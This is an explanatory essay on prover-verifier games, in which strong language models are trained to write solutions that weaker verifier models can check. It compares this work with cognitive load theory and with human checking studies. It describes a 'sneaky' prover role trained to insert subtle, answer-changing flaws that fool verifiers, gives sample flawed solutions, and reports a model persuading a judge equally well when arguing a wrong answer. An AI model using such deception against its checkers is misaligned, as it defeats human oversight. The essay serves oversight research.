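# Does Text That Small Models Can Check Also Reduce Cognitive Load for Human Readers?

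## What do "checkable by a small model" and "cognitive load" mean?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write out their working before they give an answer. People may read that working to check the answer or to learn how to solve such problems. AI researchers have mostly focused on checking. They have found ways to train a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check, partly in the hope that people will find them easier to check too.

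Educational psychologists have studied learning under the name of cognitive load theory since the 1980s. They start from the observation that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once, and they run experiments to find which ways of laying out a solution help beginners. Their advice (small steps, no clutter, related things close together) sounds a lot like what a weak model would need too. The similarity may or may not go deeper, and the two fields use different terms and have tended to measure different things.

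Take a problem of the sort that fills primary-school workbooks, which is also roughly the level at which the main experiments on checkable text took place. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 5 pencils to each of 22 pupils, and splits the rest equally between 2 clubs. How many does each club get? A plain solution has four steps:

1. 6 × 24 = 144 pencils in all
2. 5 × 22 = 110 pencils for the pupils
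3. 144 − 110 = 34 pencils left over
4. 34 ÷ 2 = 17 pencils for each club

### Why have a weaker model check a stronger one?

Developers train language models partly on human feedback, in which people grade or compare a model's outputs and training favours outputs like the ones they preferred. This fails when the graders cannot tell a good output from a bad one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) says that feedback has to stay accurate even as AI systems reach and pass expert level.

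The usual solution assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Most people need a while to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but they can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, describe this as a hypothesis that many oversight methods share. Whether checking is easier depends on what the solver writes down. If a model answers the pencil problem with only "17", the checker has to do all the work again. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give a similar example, a single sentence that states the answer. It is as short as possible and repeats nothing, but most people would not count it as reasoning.

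A human grader and a small language model are both weaker than the model they check, but in different ways, so substituting one for the other needs a reason. Kirchner and colleagues say their ultimate concern is human readers, but they trained against small models for three reasons. First, developers already use language models to help judge outputs, which scales better than relying on people alone. Second, researchers can vary the size of the checking model to see how legibility changes with the gap between writer and checker. Third, where human feedback is limited, text that a weaker model can verify may also become a little easier for people. Kenton and colleagues also used weak models in place of human judges, to save money and run more experiments.

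Most of that is about what makes research practical. Only the remark about human feedback running short concerns the human reader, and it is a cautiously worded conjecture.

There is also a case for weak checkers that doesn't depend on human readers. Roytburg and colleagues point to small models that monitor larger ones for signs of trouble, and to distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's written reasoning. The small model is the reader in both cases, so checkable text could be useful there even if it didn't help people.

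### Prover, verifier and legibility

In their work at OpenAI, Kirchner and colleagues call the stronger model the prover and the weaker one the verifier. The prover writes a solution to a problem, ending in a final answer. The verifier reads the problem and the solution and gives a score between 0 and 1 to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. The two models then train against each other in a setup called a prover-verifier game.

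"Small" here means small relative to the model that writes the text. In the runs that Kirchner and colleagues describe in most detail, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation used for a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used a much narrower gap, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the model that wrote the solutions and 1.5 billion in the verifier.

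A solution is checkable if a weaker model can reliably judge whether it is correct. The formal definition has two parts, completeness and soundness, which are terms from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science. In this definition, $x$ is the problem, $\pi(x)$ is the prover's solution to it, $z'$ is any solution anyone might offer, and $v$ is the verifier's score. The function $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,z)$ equals 1 if the final answer in a solution $z$ matches the true answer, and 0 otherwise.

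Completeness means that the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions:

$$\forall x:\quad \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi(x))=1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi(x))=1$$

Soundness means that the verifier rejects wrong solutions, including ones that somebody wrote in order to fool it:

$$\forall x,\ \forall z':\quad \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,z')=0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,z')=0$$

A prover counts as checkable if some verifier is both complete and sound. Both conditions are needed because a verifier could be complete just by giving every solution a 1, or sound just by giving every solution a 0. A useful verifier accepts the four steps above and rejects a version in which the third line reads 144 − 110 = 44 and each club gets 22.

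The formulas above follow Kim and Lee. Kirchner and colleagues have a stricter completeness condition, under which the prover must also get every problem right. Kim and Lee object that this mixes up correctness and checkability, since a model can fail on some problems and still give perfectly checkable solutions to others. That seems right, and it matters for human readers too, because someone can ask whether a text is easy to check without first assuming that it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues have a weaker soundness condition, under which the verifier has to reject wrong solutions only from models of the same family as the prover, on the grounds that those are the models whose answers it will see.

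$\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ depends only on the final answer. Suppose a solution contains 6 × 24 = 134 and 5 × 22 = 100. Both products are wrong, but 134 − 100 is still 34 and each club still gets 17, so the solution counts as correct under the formula, though a teacher would not mark it correct.

No neural network will satisfy a condition that must hold for all $x$, so Kirchner and colleagues use rates instead. The prover should be right most of the time, and the verifier should accept most of the prover's correct solutions and rarely accept wrong ones that an adversary has produced with limited effort.

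Using a weak judge does not guarantee even the relaxed kind of soundness. In one set-up, Kenton and colleagues let a model choose an answer to a question, argue for it, and take questions from a judge model, which then gave its verdict. The model convinced the judge just as well when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so a text can persuade a weak reader without helping that reader check anything.

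Legibility is the broader notion, and researchers disagree about what it means, as Roytburg and colleagues complain. Kirchner and colleagues call an output legible if a reader can understand it fully enough to spot any error. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask only whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, and they have another language model grade this from 0 to 4. Confused or incorrect reasoning can still get full marks. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need. All five models they tested scored above 97 per cent on legibility, which suggests that the bar is not high. A readable solution with a hidden error could pass their test but fail to meet Kirchner and colleagues' definition. Anyone who wants to check a solution needs the stricter sense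 of legibility, which is how easily a reader, human or model, can follow the text well enough to spot any error. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

Legible text does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer, and Kirchner and colleagues treat explaining a model's reasoning as a separate aim. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of a model's written reasoning changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. Judge models could only partly identify from the text which steps had mattered, and they did worst when the answer was correct.

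### Working memory and the kinds of load

Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about. It can handle only a few new items at a time and soon loses them, and cognitive load theory builds on this fact, as *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) explains. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* gives two estimates of the limit, about seven items from the psychologist George Miller and about four from Nelson Cowan. Long-term memory has no comparable limit. Knowledge stored there as an organised whole, which psychologists call a schema, comes back into working memory as a single item, however many parts it has. A fluent reader of English takes in the word "characteristics" (an example from Sweller and colleagues) at a glance, while someone still learning the alphabet has to assemble it from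 its letters.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on this small store. Some of it, called intrinsic load, comes from the material itself. For example, to see how many pencils are left, a reader has to relate the total, the number handed out and the remainder, however the problem is worded. Intrinsic load changes only if the material to be learned changes or the reader comes to know more.

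Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and what the instructions make the reader do. Suppose a solution begins by defining P as the number of pencils the school bought and Q as the number it gave away, and the third line reads "P − Q = 34". The subtraction is the same as before, but the reader now has to remember what P and Q stand for.

Textbooks often list a third kind, germane load, but theorists have since redefined it. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues treated it as a useful load that replaced extraneous load when a better layout removed some. The total should then have stayed the same, but numerous experiments found that it went down. The theorists now use the term for the working memory that a person devotes to intrinsic load, so it no longer adds anything to the total. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes Slava Kalyuga's argument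 that the older notion was essentially indistinguishable from intrinsic load and might be redundant. That leaves intrinsic and extraneous load, and a writer who has to explain a given problem to a given reader can change only the extraneous load.

### Counting elements in the pencil problem

Both kinds of load depend on element interactivity, the number of items that a person must hold in mind together to understand something. An element can be a number, a symbol or an idea. Elements interact when one of them makes no sense without the others. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* gives the bold, italic and underline features in a Microsoft program as an example of low interactivity, because a person can learn any one of them and ignore the rest. Learning a hundred such features would take a long time but would not strain working memory. Statistical analysis, by contrast,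 is hard because so many of its steps depend on one another.

Researchers count elements by hand, with a particular kind of learner in mind. For a novice, the formula "area = base × height" has four elements: the three quantities and the multiplication that connects them. Here is the pencil problem, counted the same way.

| Step | What the reader must hold together | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 24 = 144 | boxes, pencils per box, multiplication, total | 4 |
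| 5 × 22 = 110 | pencils per pupil, pupils, multiplication, number given away | 4 |
| 144 − 110 = 34 | total, number given away, subtraction, remainder | 4 |
| 34 ÷ 2 = 17 | remainder, clubs, division, share | 4 |

So each step is at Cowan's limit and well within Miller's. The steps depend on one another, because 144, 110 and 34 each appear twice, first as a result and then as an input. If we count each of those numbers once, the whole problem has 13 elements (nine quantities and four operations), too many for anyone to take in at once if the material is new. But a reader working on paper can forget 6 and 24 once 144 is written down, and look back at 144 for the third step.

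The counts are rough. Someone who included the equals sign or the units might get five or six per step, and researchers who count every symbol get 15 for the three short lines that solve 3x = 9. The counts also depend on the reader. A shopkeeper who works out remaining stock every evening probably sees the third step as one familiar move. The counts are useful for comparing two layouts of the same problem for the same sort of reader, but even then small differences mean little, so most experiments compare materials whose counts differ widely.

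### How researchers measure load

Nobody can observe the load on working memory directly, so researchers estimate it. The usual measures are these:

- Effort ratings: people mark how much mental effort a task took, originally on a nine-point scale, though some researchers doubt what such ratings capture.
- NASA-TLX: a questionnaire from the American space agency on which people rate a task's mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things.
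- A second task: people do something else at the same time, such as tapping a rhythm with one foot, and a worse rhythm points to a heavier load from the main task.
- Reading time: the researcher times how long people take to read a text or to reach a verdict on it.

### Judging, effort and learning

A text can help someone judge a solution correctly, spare them effort, or teach them something, but it doesn't always do all three. Suppose three twelve-year-olds each get a written solution to the pencil problem and have to decide whether it is right.

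Ana's copy ends with an extra line, 17 + 17 + 110 = 144. She does the sum, sees that no pencil is missing, and marks the solution correct after ten seconds. She rates the effort at 2 out of 9. A week later she gets a problem about bottles and crates and doesn't know how to begin, because she never looked at the steps.

The third step is blank in Ben's copy. He works out the 34 himself, then makes a mistake in the halving and marks a correct solution as wrong. He rates the effort at 8. The teacher shows him his mistake, and the following week he does the bottle problem without help.

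Chloe's copy reads smoothly but contains the faulty subtraction, 144 − 110 = 44. She finds it very clear, gives it a 2 for effort, and accepts it.

Ana and Chloe report the same effort, but only Ana's verdict is right. Ben worked much harder than Ana and did worse on the check, but only he can now solve the next problem.

Students make a similar mistake about themselves. Sweller and colleagues note that they often take ease of reading as a sign that they have understood a text and will do well on a later test. A better sign is whether they can produce keywords for the text some time after reading it. Students also make the opposite error when they struggle through a problem and conclude that so much effort must have taught them something.

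Published studies also differ in which of these they measure. Kirchner and colleagues measured how accurately people judged solutions under time pressure and how long they took, which tells us about judging and perhaps a little about effort. Cognitive load research has mainly measured learning. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experiments behind the classic effects did not try to measure load directly. Researchers used the theory to design a layout, and if people learned more from it, they credited reduced load and took the result as support for the theory.

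## How is a model trained to write for a weaker checker?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a language model mathematics. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks only their final answers, not the working, and training makes solutions with correct answers more likely. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way on primary-school problems, its accuracy rose a lot, but it began to solve each problem several times in different ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People under time pressure also found its solutions harder to judge.

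The reward therefore also depends on a reader, a small verifier model. The verifier needs its own training because an untrained one is easy to fool.

### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues devised the prover-verifier game for yes-or-no questions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. Their goals align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the prover's messages are useful to the verifier only to the extent that it can check them.

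The result depends heavily on the order in which the prover and verifier fix their strategies (in practice, their network weights). Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game. If the verifier sees the question before it fixes its strategy, it can settle on that question's answer and ignore the prover. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever it sends, and the prover's best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, a sound way of checking is one stable outcome, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. The game works properly only when the verifier commits first and the question comes afterwards. The prover then replies with whatever that verifier finds most convincing, so a verifier that is easily fooled scores badly.

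They tried the game on small images that each contained a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour but could process only part of the image, and the prover sent it coordinates to look at. After training, they froze the verifier and went on training the prover to fool it. Every "yes" from the verifier was still right, and 99 per cent were right when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover got none right under the same attacks, because its training had included no dishonest messages and so had not required it to check them.

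### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to worked solutions in ordinary language. They took a standard set of primary-school word problems, added 100,000 generated by ChatGPT, and gave each player half, so the verifier never trained on the prover's problems. Both players came from the GPT-4 family and had been lightly trained on mathematical text, including derivations written by people.

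Each round starts with the verifier. For every problem the researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, sorted by final answer, and train the verifier on pairs of them. Write $V(x,z)$ for the verifier's score, which in practice can be any number and not just one between 0 and 1. For a correct solution $z_c$ and a wrong one $z_w$, the quantity to minimise is essentially

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z_c)-V(x,z_w)\big)$$

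where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (A further small term keeps the scores centred near zero.) Suppose the four-step solution to the pencil problem scores 1.5 and the version with 144 − 110 = 44 scores 0.5. The loss is then about 0.31. If the scores were the other way round it would be 1.31, and training would push them apart in the right direction. Nobody tells the verifier where the mistake is.

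The prover comes next. It is a single model that plays two roles under different prompts. In the helpful role, it has to solve the problem correctly. In the sneaky role, the prompt also includes an instruction to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. The reward in both roles depends on the verifier's score.

In the next round, both models go back to their starting weights. Only the verifier's training data changes, and it now includes solutions from earlier provers. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains that this helps because a trick that fooled the last verifier is now among the labelled wrong solutions, so the sneaky prover needs a new one. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needs more and more training to find one.

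Some of the early tricks were absurd. One high-scoring wrong solution to a problem about selling lemonade included speculation about whether the seller's relatives had pressured him. Later flaws were harder to see. In a problem that recurs in these experiments, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 75.

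### The reward, with numbers

For each problem and role the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let $V'(x,z_i)$ be the score of solution $z_i$ minus the average score of its batch. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it does not. The main reward is

$$R(z_i)=\begin{cases} a_i\,V'(x,z_i) & \text{if } V'(x,z_i)>0\\[2pt] -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

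Suppose a prover writes four solutions to the pencil problem. One has the four clear steps and a centred score of 2. Another contains the faulty subtraction but reads well, and scores 1. A third reaches 17 in one crowded line and scores −1. The last is muddled and wrong, and scores −2. The table gives their rewards under the main formula and under two alternatives that Kirchner and colleagues also tried. (The alternatives use scores that have not been centred, but the average here is zero, so it makes no difference.)

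| Solution | Score | Main reward, helpful role | Main reward, sneaky role | Correctness first, helpful role | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smooth, wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Crowded, correct | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Muddled, wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

In the helpful role, the crowded solution has the right answer but gets −1, the same reward as the muddled wrong one. This pushes the prover towards checkable writing, even after it stops making mistakes. If all four solutions were correct and scored 3, 1, −1 and −3, the rewards would be 3, 1, −1 and −1, so the prover could increase its reward only by getting higher scores from the verifier.

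The formula can penalize a correct solution more than a wrong one. A wrong solution just above average, at 0.1, loses only 0.1, while a correct one just below average loses a full point. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to prioritize convincingness, and because this worked better in practice than prioritizing correctness.

That alternative gives a solution its verifier score if it suits the role and a flat −2 if it doesn't. Under this reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, which a tiny classifier could tell apart throughout training. A verifier can then get nearly all its labels right by recognising the style, without checking any of the arithmetic. Under the main reward, the styles also separated in the first round, but by the last round the classifier did about as well as chance. The score-only reward, which has no roles, made verifiers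 somewhat harder to fool but had no clear benefit for human judges.

### What the theorem proves, and for whom

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised form of the game. The verifier commits first, knowing that the prover will make its best reply. A verifier and a helpful prover are part of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which neither player then has a reason to change, if and only if the pair is complete and sound. Their strict definition of these terms also requires the prover to get every problem right.

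The proof requires two conditions on the prover's reward. Any solution that suits the prover's role must earn more than any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, one with a higher score from the verifier must earn more. At equilibrium, the helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, because it could earn more by replacing a wrong solution with a correct one. The verifier also can't give any wrong solution a score above zero, because the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution.

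Real models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. In the theorem, a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but a language model samples its words at random and can represent only some of those rules. Training also isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, or even come close. The main reward breaks the first condition, as the two equal penalties in the table show. The only version of the reward that more or less meets the theorem's conditions worked worse.

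A further gap, which matters more for human readers, is that the theorem puts no limit on how capable the verifier is. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar result, explicitly assume that a perfect classifier exists. A perfect classifier could solve the pencil problem and accept a solution that was only "17", and that prover and verifier would count as complete and sound. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a solution to show its working. That reason has to come from the verifier's weakness, which is a feature of the experiments and not a premise of the proof.

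*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) places the game in a wider family of protocols, tests them with language models on a code-checking task, and identifies important theoretical limitations in the 2021 protocol that Kirchner and colleagues built on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, while a person may get even a prescribed check wrong.

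### How weak should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of several sizes. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute ($10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1.8}$). Outside that range, it went wrong in two different ways.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One prover's solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeatedly said it would define useful concepts, with sentences like "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels." It later multiplied 3 by 5 to get 190, changed the ages into dollars, and ended with someone having paid $385. The likely explanation is that a verifier this small can recognize phrases that tend to appear in careful solutions but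 can't check a multiplication, so it rewards the phrases.

With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but poorly legible, and the verifier got no harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. It may also be that a verifier able to solve the problem has little need to read the working, as with the perfect classifier above. They also can't rule out the mix of training data as the cause, since they had tuned it only for the verifier a thousandth the size of the prover.

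Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers only to attack the verifiers, using three different rewards. After the first round of training, none of these provers beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Provers trained on two of the three rewards kept beating the verifier with a thousandth of the compute until round 4.

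### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues' prover, which was trained to write checkable text, was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. This loss is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the prover's accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 80 per cent for the other model. According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone did.

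Part of the loss in accuracy may come from making the prover find the answer and explain it in the same text. A person with a hard problem usually fills a page with false starts and then writes out a clean copy. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the work between two models, partly for accuracy and partly because they worried that pressure on a model's own reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions.

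Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's text for the verifier. In its faithful role the translator has to keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it has to argue for a wrong one. They gave the sneaky translator the true answer, so that it didn't have to solve the problem in order to avoid the solution. Otherwise the game proceeds much as before, over eight rounds, with a reward adapted from the main one above. On 1,024 test problems, this is how often each system's final answer was right:

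| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and the tax almost disappeared. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so this result is less surprising than it looks. The comparison with the ordinary game is also weak, because Kim and Lee ran their own version and stopped it at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They note that the prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

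So the accuracy is safe, but it is still unclear whether the rewritten text supports the answer. Kim and Lee did not test this on people, but they print some samples. One problem asks for the total number of books a library lends if it lends 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator used five steps with headings, two of which only restated the problem. By round 8 it used two steps, 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, and then gave the answer as 168.

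This version no longer shows the addition. Kim and Lee present the change as an improvement because the text gets straight to the point, but the sneaky translator's text from the same round has the same two steps and ends with 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to notice that the problem asks for a total and then add 42 and 126 without help. This is only one sample, but it shows that a game of this kind can end with text that shows less of the working, even though the prompt asked for text without logical leaps.

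Another weak point in the design is that the faithful translator has to write up a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong, which happens on 43 per cent of the test problems. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that in such cases the goal of both translators is to trick the verifier. Their practical reward still penalizes a persuasive rewriting of a wrong answer less than an unpersuasive one. An above-average score for a wrong answer becomes a penalty of the same size, which cannot exceed about 1.7 points with four rewritings per problem and their scaling, while a below-average score brings a flat penalty of 2 points. The reader's protection therefore depends on whether the verifier has learned to reject such texts.

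### Readers that continue or learn

More recent methods use a reader that has to do something with the text, not just score it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's solution at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of its length and give the first part to a smaller model. The writer gets a little credit for its own answer and is also rewarded if the smaller model goes on to reach the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues use the same idea to measure legibility, and call it transfer utility.

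With a writer of 7 billion parameters and a reader of 3 billion, this method scored 77.0 per cent on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, against 76.2 per cent for training on correctness alone. The gain was larger on primary-school problems, at 92.0 per cent against 89.4. These results show no legibility tax, if being easy to continue counts as legibility. But with models from another family, the method scored 45.0 per cent and correctness training 50.0, so it does not always avoid the tax. The method also has no sneaky role, and the smaller model is not trained. A writer could earn the reward by giving the answer away early, which would help a reader finish the solution but not check it.

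In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) have three models continue the writer's text and reward the writer when they reach its own answer, right or wrong. These three models are about as large as the writer, so this is not quite training for a weak checker, but the results bear on where the tax comes from. In one of the two models they trained, this reward alone cut accuracy by 3.2 points on average across four tests. A single reward that combined it with correctness still left the model less accurate than before training. Adding a separate step that trained only the words of the final answer, not the reasoning, raised accuracy to 1.8 points above the starting level, about one point short of what correctness training alone achieved. Like Kim and Lee's translator, this step keeps the two aims apart, and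 the two results together make it fairly likely that much of the tax comes from mixing them.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), from Sakana AI, describes a method that is closer to teaching. A teacher model is given both a problem and its solution, and has to write only an explanation that connects them. The reward rises with the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. On its own, this would reward a teacher for repeating the solution, so the method subtracts a penalty for steps to which the student assigns low probability, given the problem and the text so far. The penalty counts the worst single step as well as the average, because otherwise a teacher could offset one large leap with many easy steps.

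New students trained on the explanations averaged 49.5 per cent on three hard tests, against 46.6 per cent for students trained on edited reasoning from far larger models. The student used during the teacher's training was the same size as the teacher, and none of the students were people. Still, the teacher's reward depends on how the text looks to the student, which is not part of the prover-verifier game.

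### What the reward asks of the text

The main reward used by Kirchner and colleagues favours helpful solutions that reach the right final answer and that the verifier scores above their batch average. The text's readability may come partly from other sources. The prover's prompt includes instructions to explain every step in detail and to maximise the user's understanding. A small penalty also discourages the prover from drifting away from its starting model, which had trained partly on human derivations. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the run that rewarded only correctness had the same penalty and its text still became unintelligible. The prompt's effect is harder to discount, so it is difficult to say how much of the final style comes from the verifier.

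Several things that a human reader might care about are missing from the reward:

- **Correct steps.** The verifier's training labels also ignore errors that cancel out.
- **Brevity.** Extra words cost nothing unless they lower the score. In the samples that OpenAI published, the untrained prover needed two short calculations to find the age of Shawna's father. After five rounds the solution began by promising to calculate Aliya's age, which the problem had already given.
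- **Layout.** No term concerns headings, spacing, or how far a number stands from the step that uses it.
- **Effort.** A solution that the verifier can only just follow earns as much as an easy one with the same score, and reading time doesn't count.
- **Learning.** Nobody takes the solution away and sets the verifier a similar problem.

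## Do people check such text faster and more accurately?

Text from a model trained to convince a small verifier might also be easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by paying 75 contractors to judge solutions under a time limit. Their study is the main evidence that training against a small verifier helps people.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

Each contractor read a primary-school maths problem with a model's solution and had 45 seconds to mark the solution true or false. The researchers banned scratch paper, calculators, ChatGPT and the internet. They asked contractors to overlook clumsy language, to judge the whole solution and not just its answer, and to guess if time ran out. They also told contractors that they might not finish reading, and that this was deliberate.

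The time limit was tight. In a sample task from the paper, a container holds five animals, and the reader has to check the weight of each and then the total. The problem and solution are about 240 words long, plus a sum of six numbers done one addition at a time. Someone who reads four words a second would need a minute just to read it.

The solutions came from the starting model, from the model trained only for correctness (after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps), and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each model and problem, the researchers picked at most one right and one wrong solution. They left out problems that yielded only one kind, about a third of the total in each round. Every contractor got equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so someone who always answered "true" would score 50 per cent. Contractors weren't told whether their verdicts were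 right and worked for no more than four hours, which limited practice and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person, and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

The contractors judged the working, but the researchers labeled solutions right or wrong by their final answers. A contractor who answered "false" after spotting two errors that cancel out would presumably have been marked wrong. Such cases are probably too rare to change the overall results.

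### No better than the starting model

Kirchner and colleagues plot and describe people's accuracy and speed but don't state the values. The contractors reliably told the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was largest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

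People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, but no better. The game let the model solve substantially more problems while keeping the clarity it already had. OpenAI announced that the training "made the text easier for humans to evaluate", which is true compared with the correctness-only model and the early rounds. In the same announcement, OpenAI described the method more exactly, as maintaining people's ability to assess solutions.

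How much is that worth to somebody who uses the answers? Suppose people misjudge 20 per cent of the helpful prover's solutions and 40 per cent of the correctness-only model's, whether the solutions are right or wrong. The 20 per cent is invented, and the doubling is roughly what OpenAI reports. If the two models are right 60 and 80 per cent of the time, the figures that Kim and Lee give, 100 problems turn out like this:

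| Solution and verdict | Helpful prover | Correctness-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong, accepted | 8 | 8 |
| Right, rejected | 12 | 32 |
| Wrong, rejected | 32 | 12 |

People accept eight wrong answers in both cases. The two numbers would match for any starting error rate, because the correctness-only model produces half as many wrong solutions but people are twice as likely to accept each one. For someone who only wants to avoid acting on a wrong answer, the helpful prover's gain in legibility and loss in accuracy therefore cancel out. However, most of the helpful prover's solutions that people reject are wrong, whereas most of the correctness-only solutions they reject are correct.

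The correctness-only text may be hard to check partly because it is long, with repeated solutions to each problem. By 8,000 training steps, it was reaching the maximum length. Nobody can finish such a text in 45 seconds, however clear each sentence is. The study had no second group without a deadline, which would have helped separate the effect of length from that of unclear writing. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have stopped correctness training earlier, when the text was less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

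### Was the readability there all along?

The helpful prover ended at the same level as the starting model, so its readability may come from the human derivations that model was trained on. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model cannot by itself explain why the text stayed readable, since the correctness-only model was trained with the same penalty.

A comparison between rounds is more informative, since the rounds differ only in the verifier's training data. People still did better with solutions from later rounds. In the last round, they did only as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, so they must have done worse than that in the early rounds. The most likely explanation is that training against the early verifiers, which were easy to fool, made the prover's text worse for people than the starting model's, and that tougher verifiers prevented this. The verifier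 therefore seems to protect against this decline, but nobody has shown that it can make a model write more clearly than it did at the start.

A better test of inheritance would start from a model without the extra maths training. Kirchner and colleagues ran the game on such a model, and training went much the same way, but they report no human judgements of its solutions.

Experiments with model readers suggest that how checkable a model's text is after training depends heavily on the text it wrote before training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers. A separate model then guessed each answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. If the two guesses agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient.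 This test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing. Puzzles with sufficient reasoning before training tended to have it afterwards too (a rank correlation of 0.62).

They then took eight puzzles with very low scores and added a step before the correctness training, in which the model trained on explanations that a stronger model had written as if for a student. Without these explanations, the share of sufficient reasoning fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during correctness training. With two or eight explanations, it ended at 0.45 to 0.5, and with 512, at about 0.75. If human readers are at all similar, even light training on human derivations would have given Kirchner and colleagues' prover a large head start.

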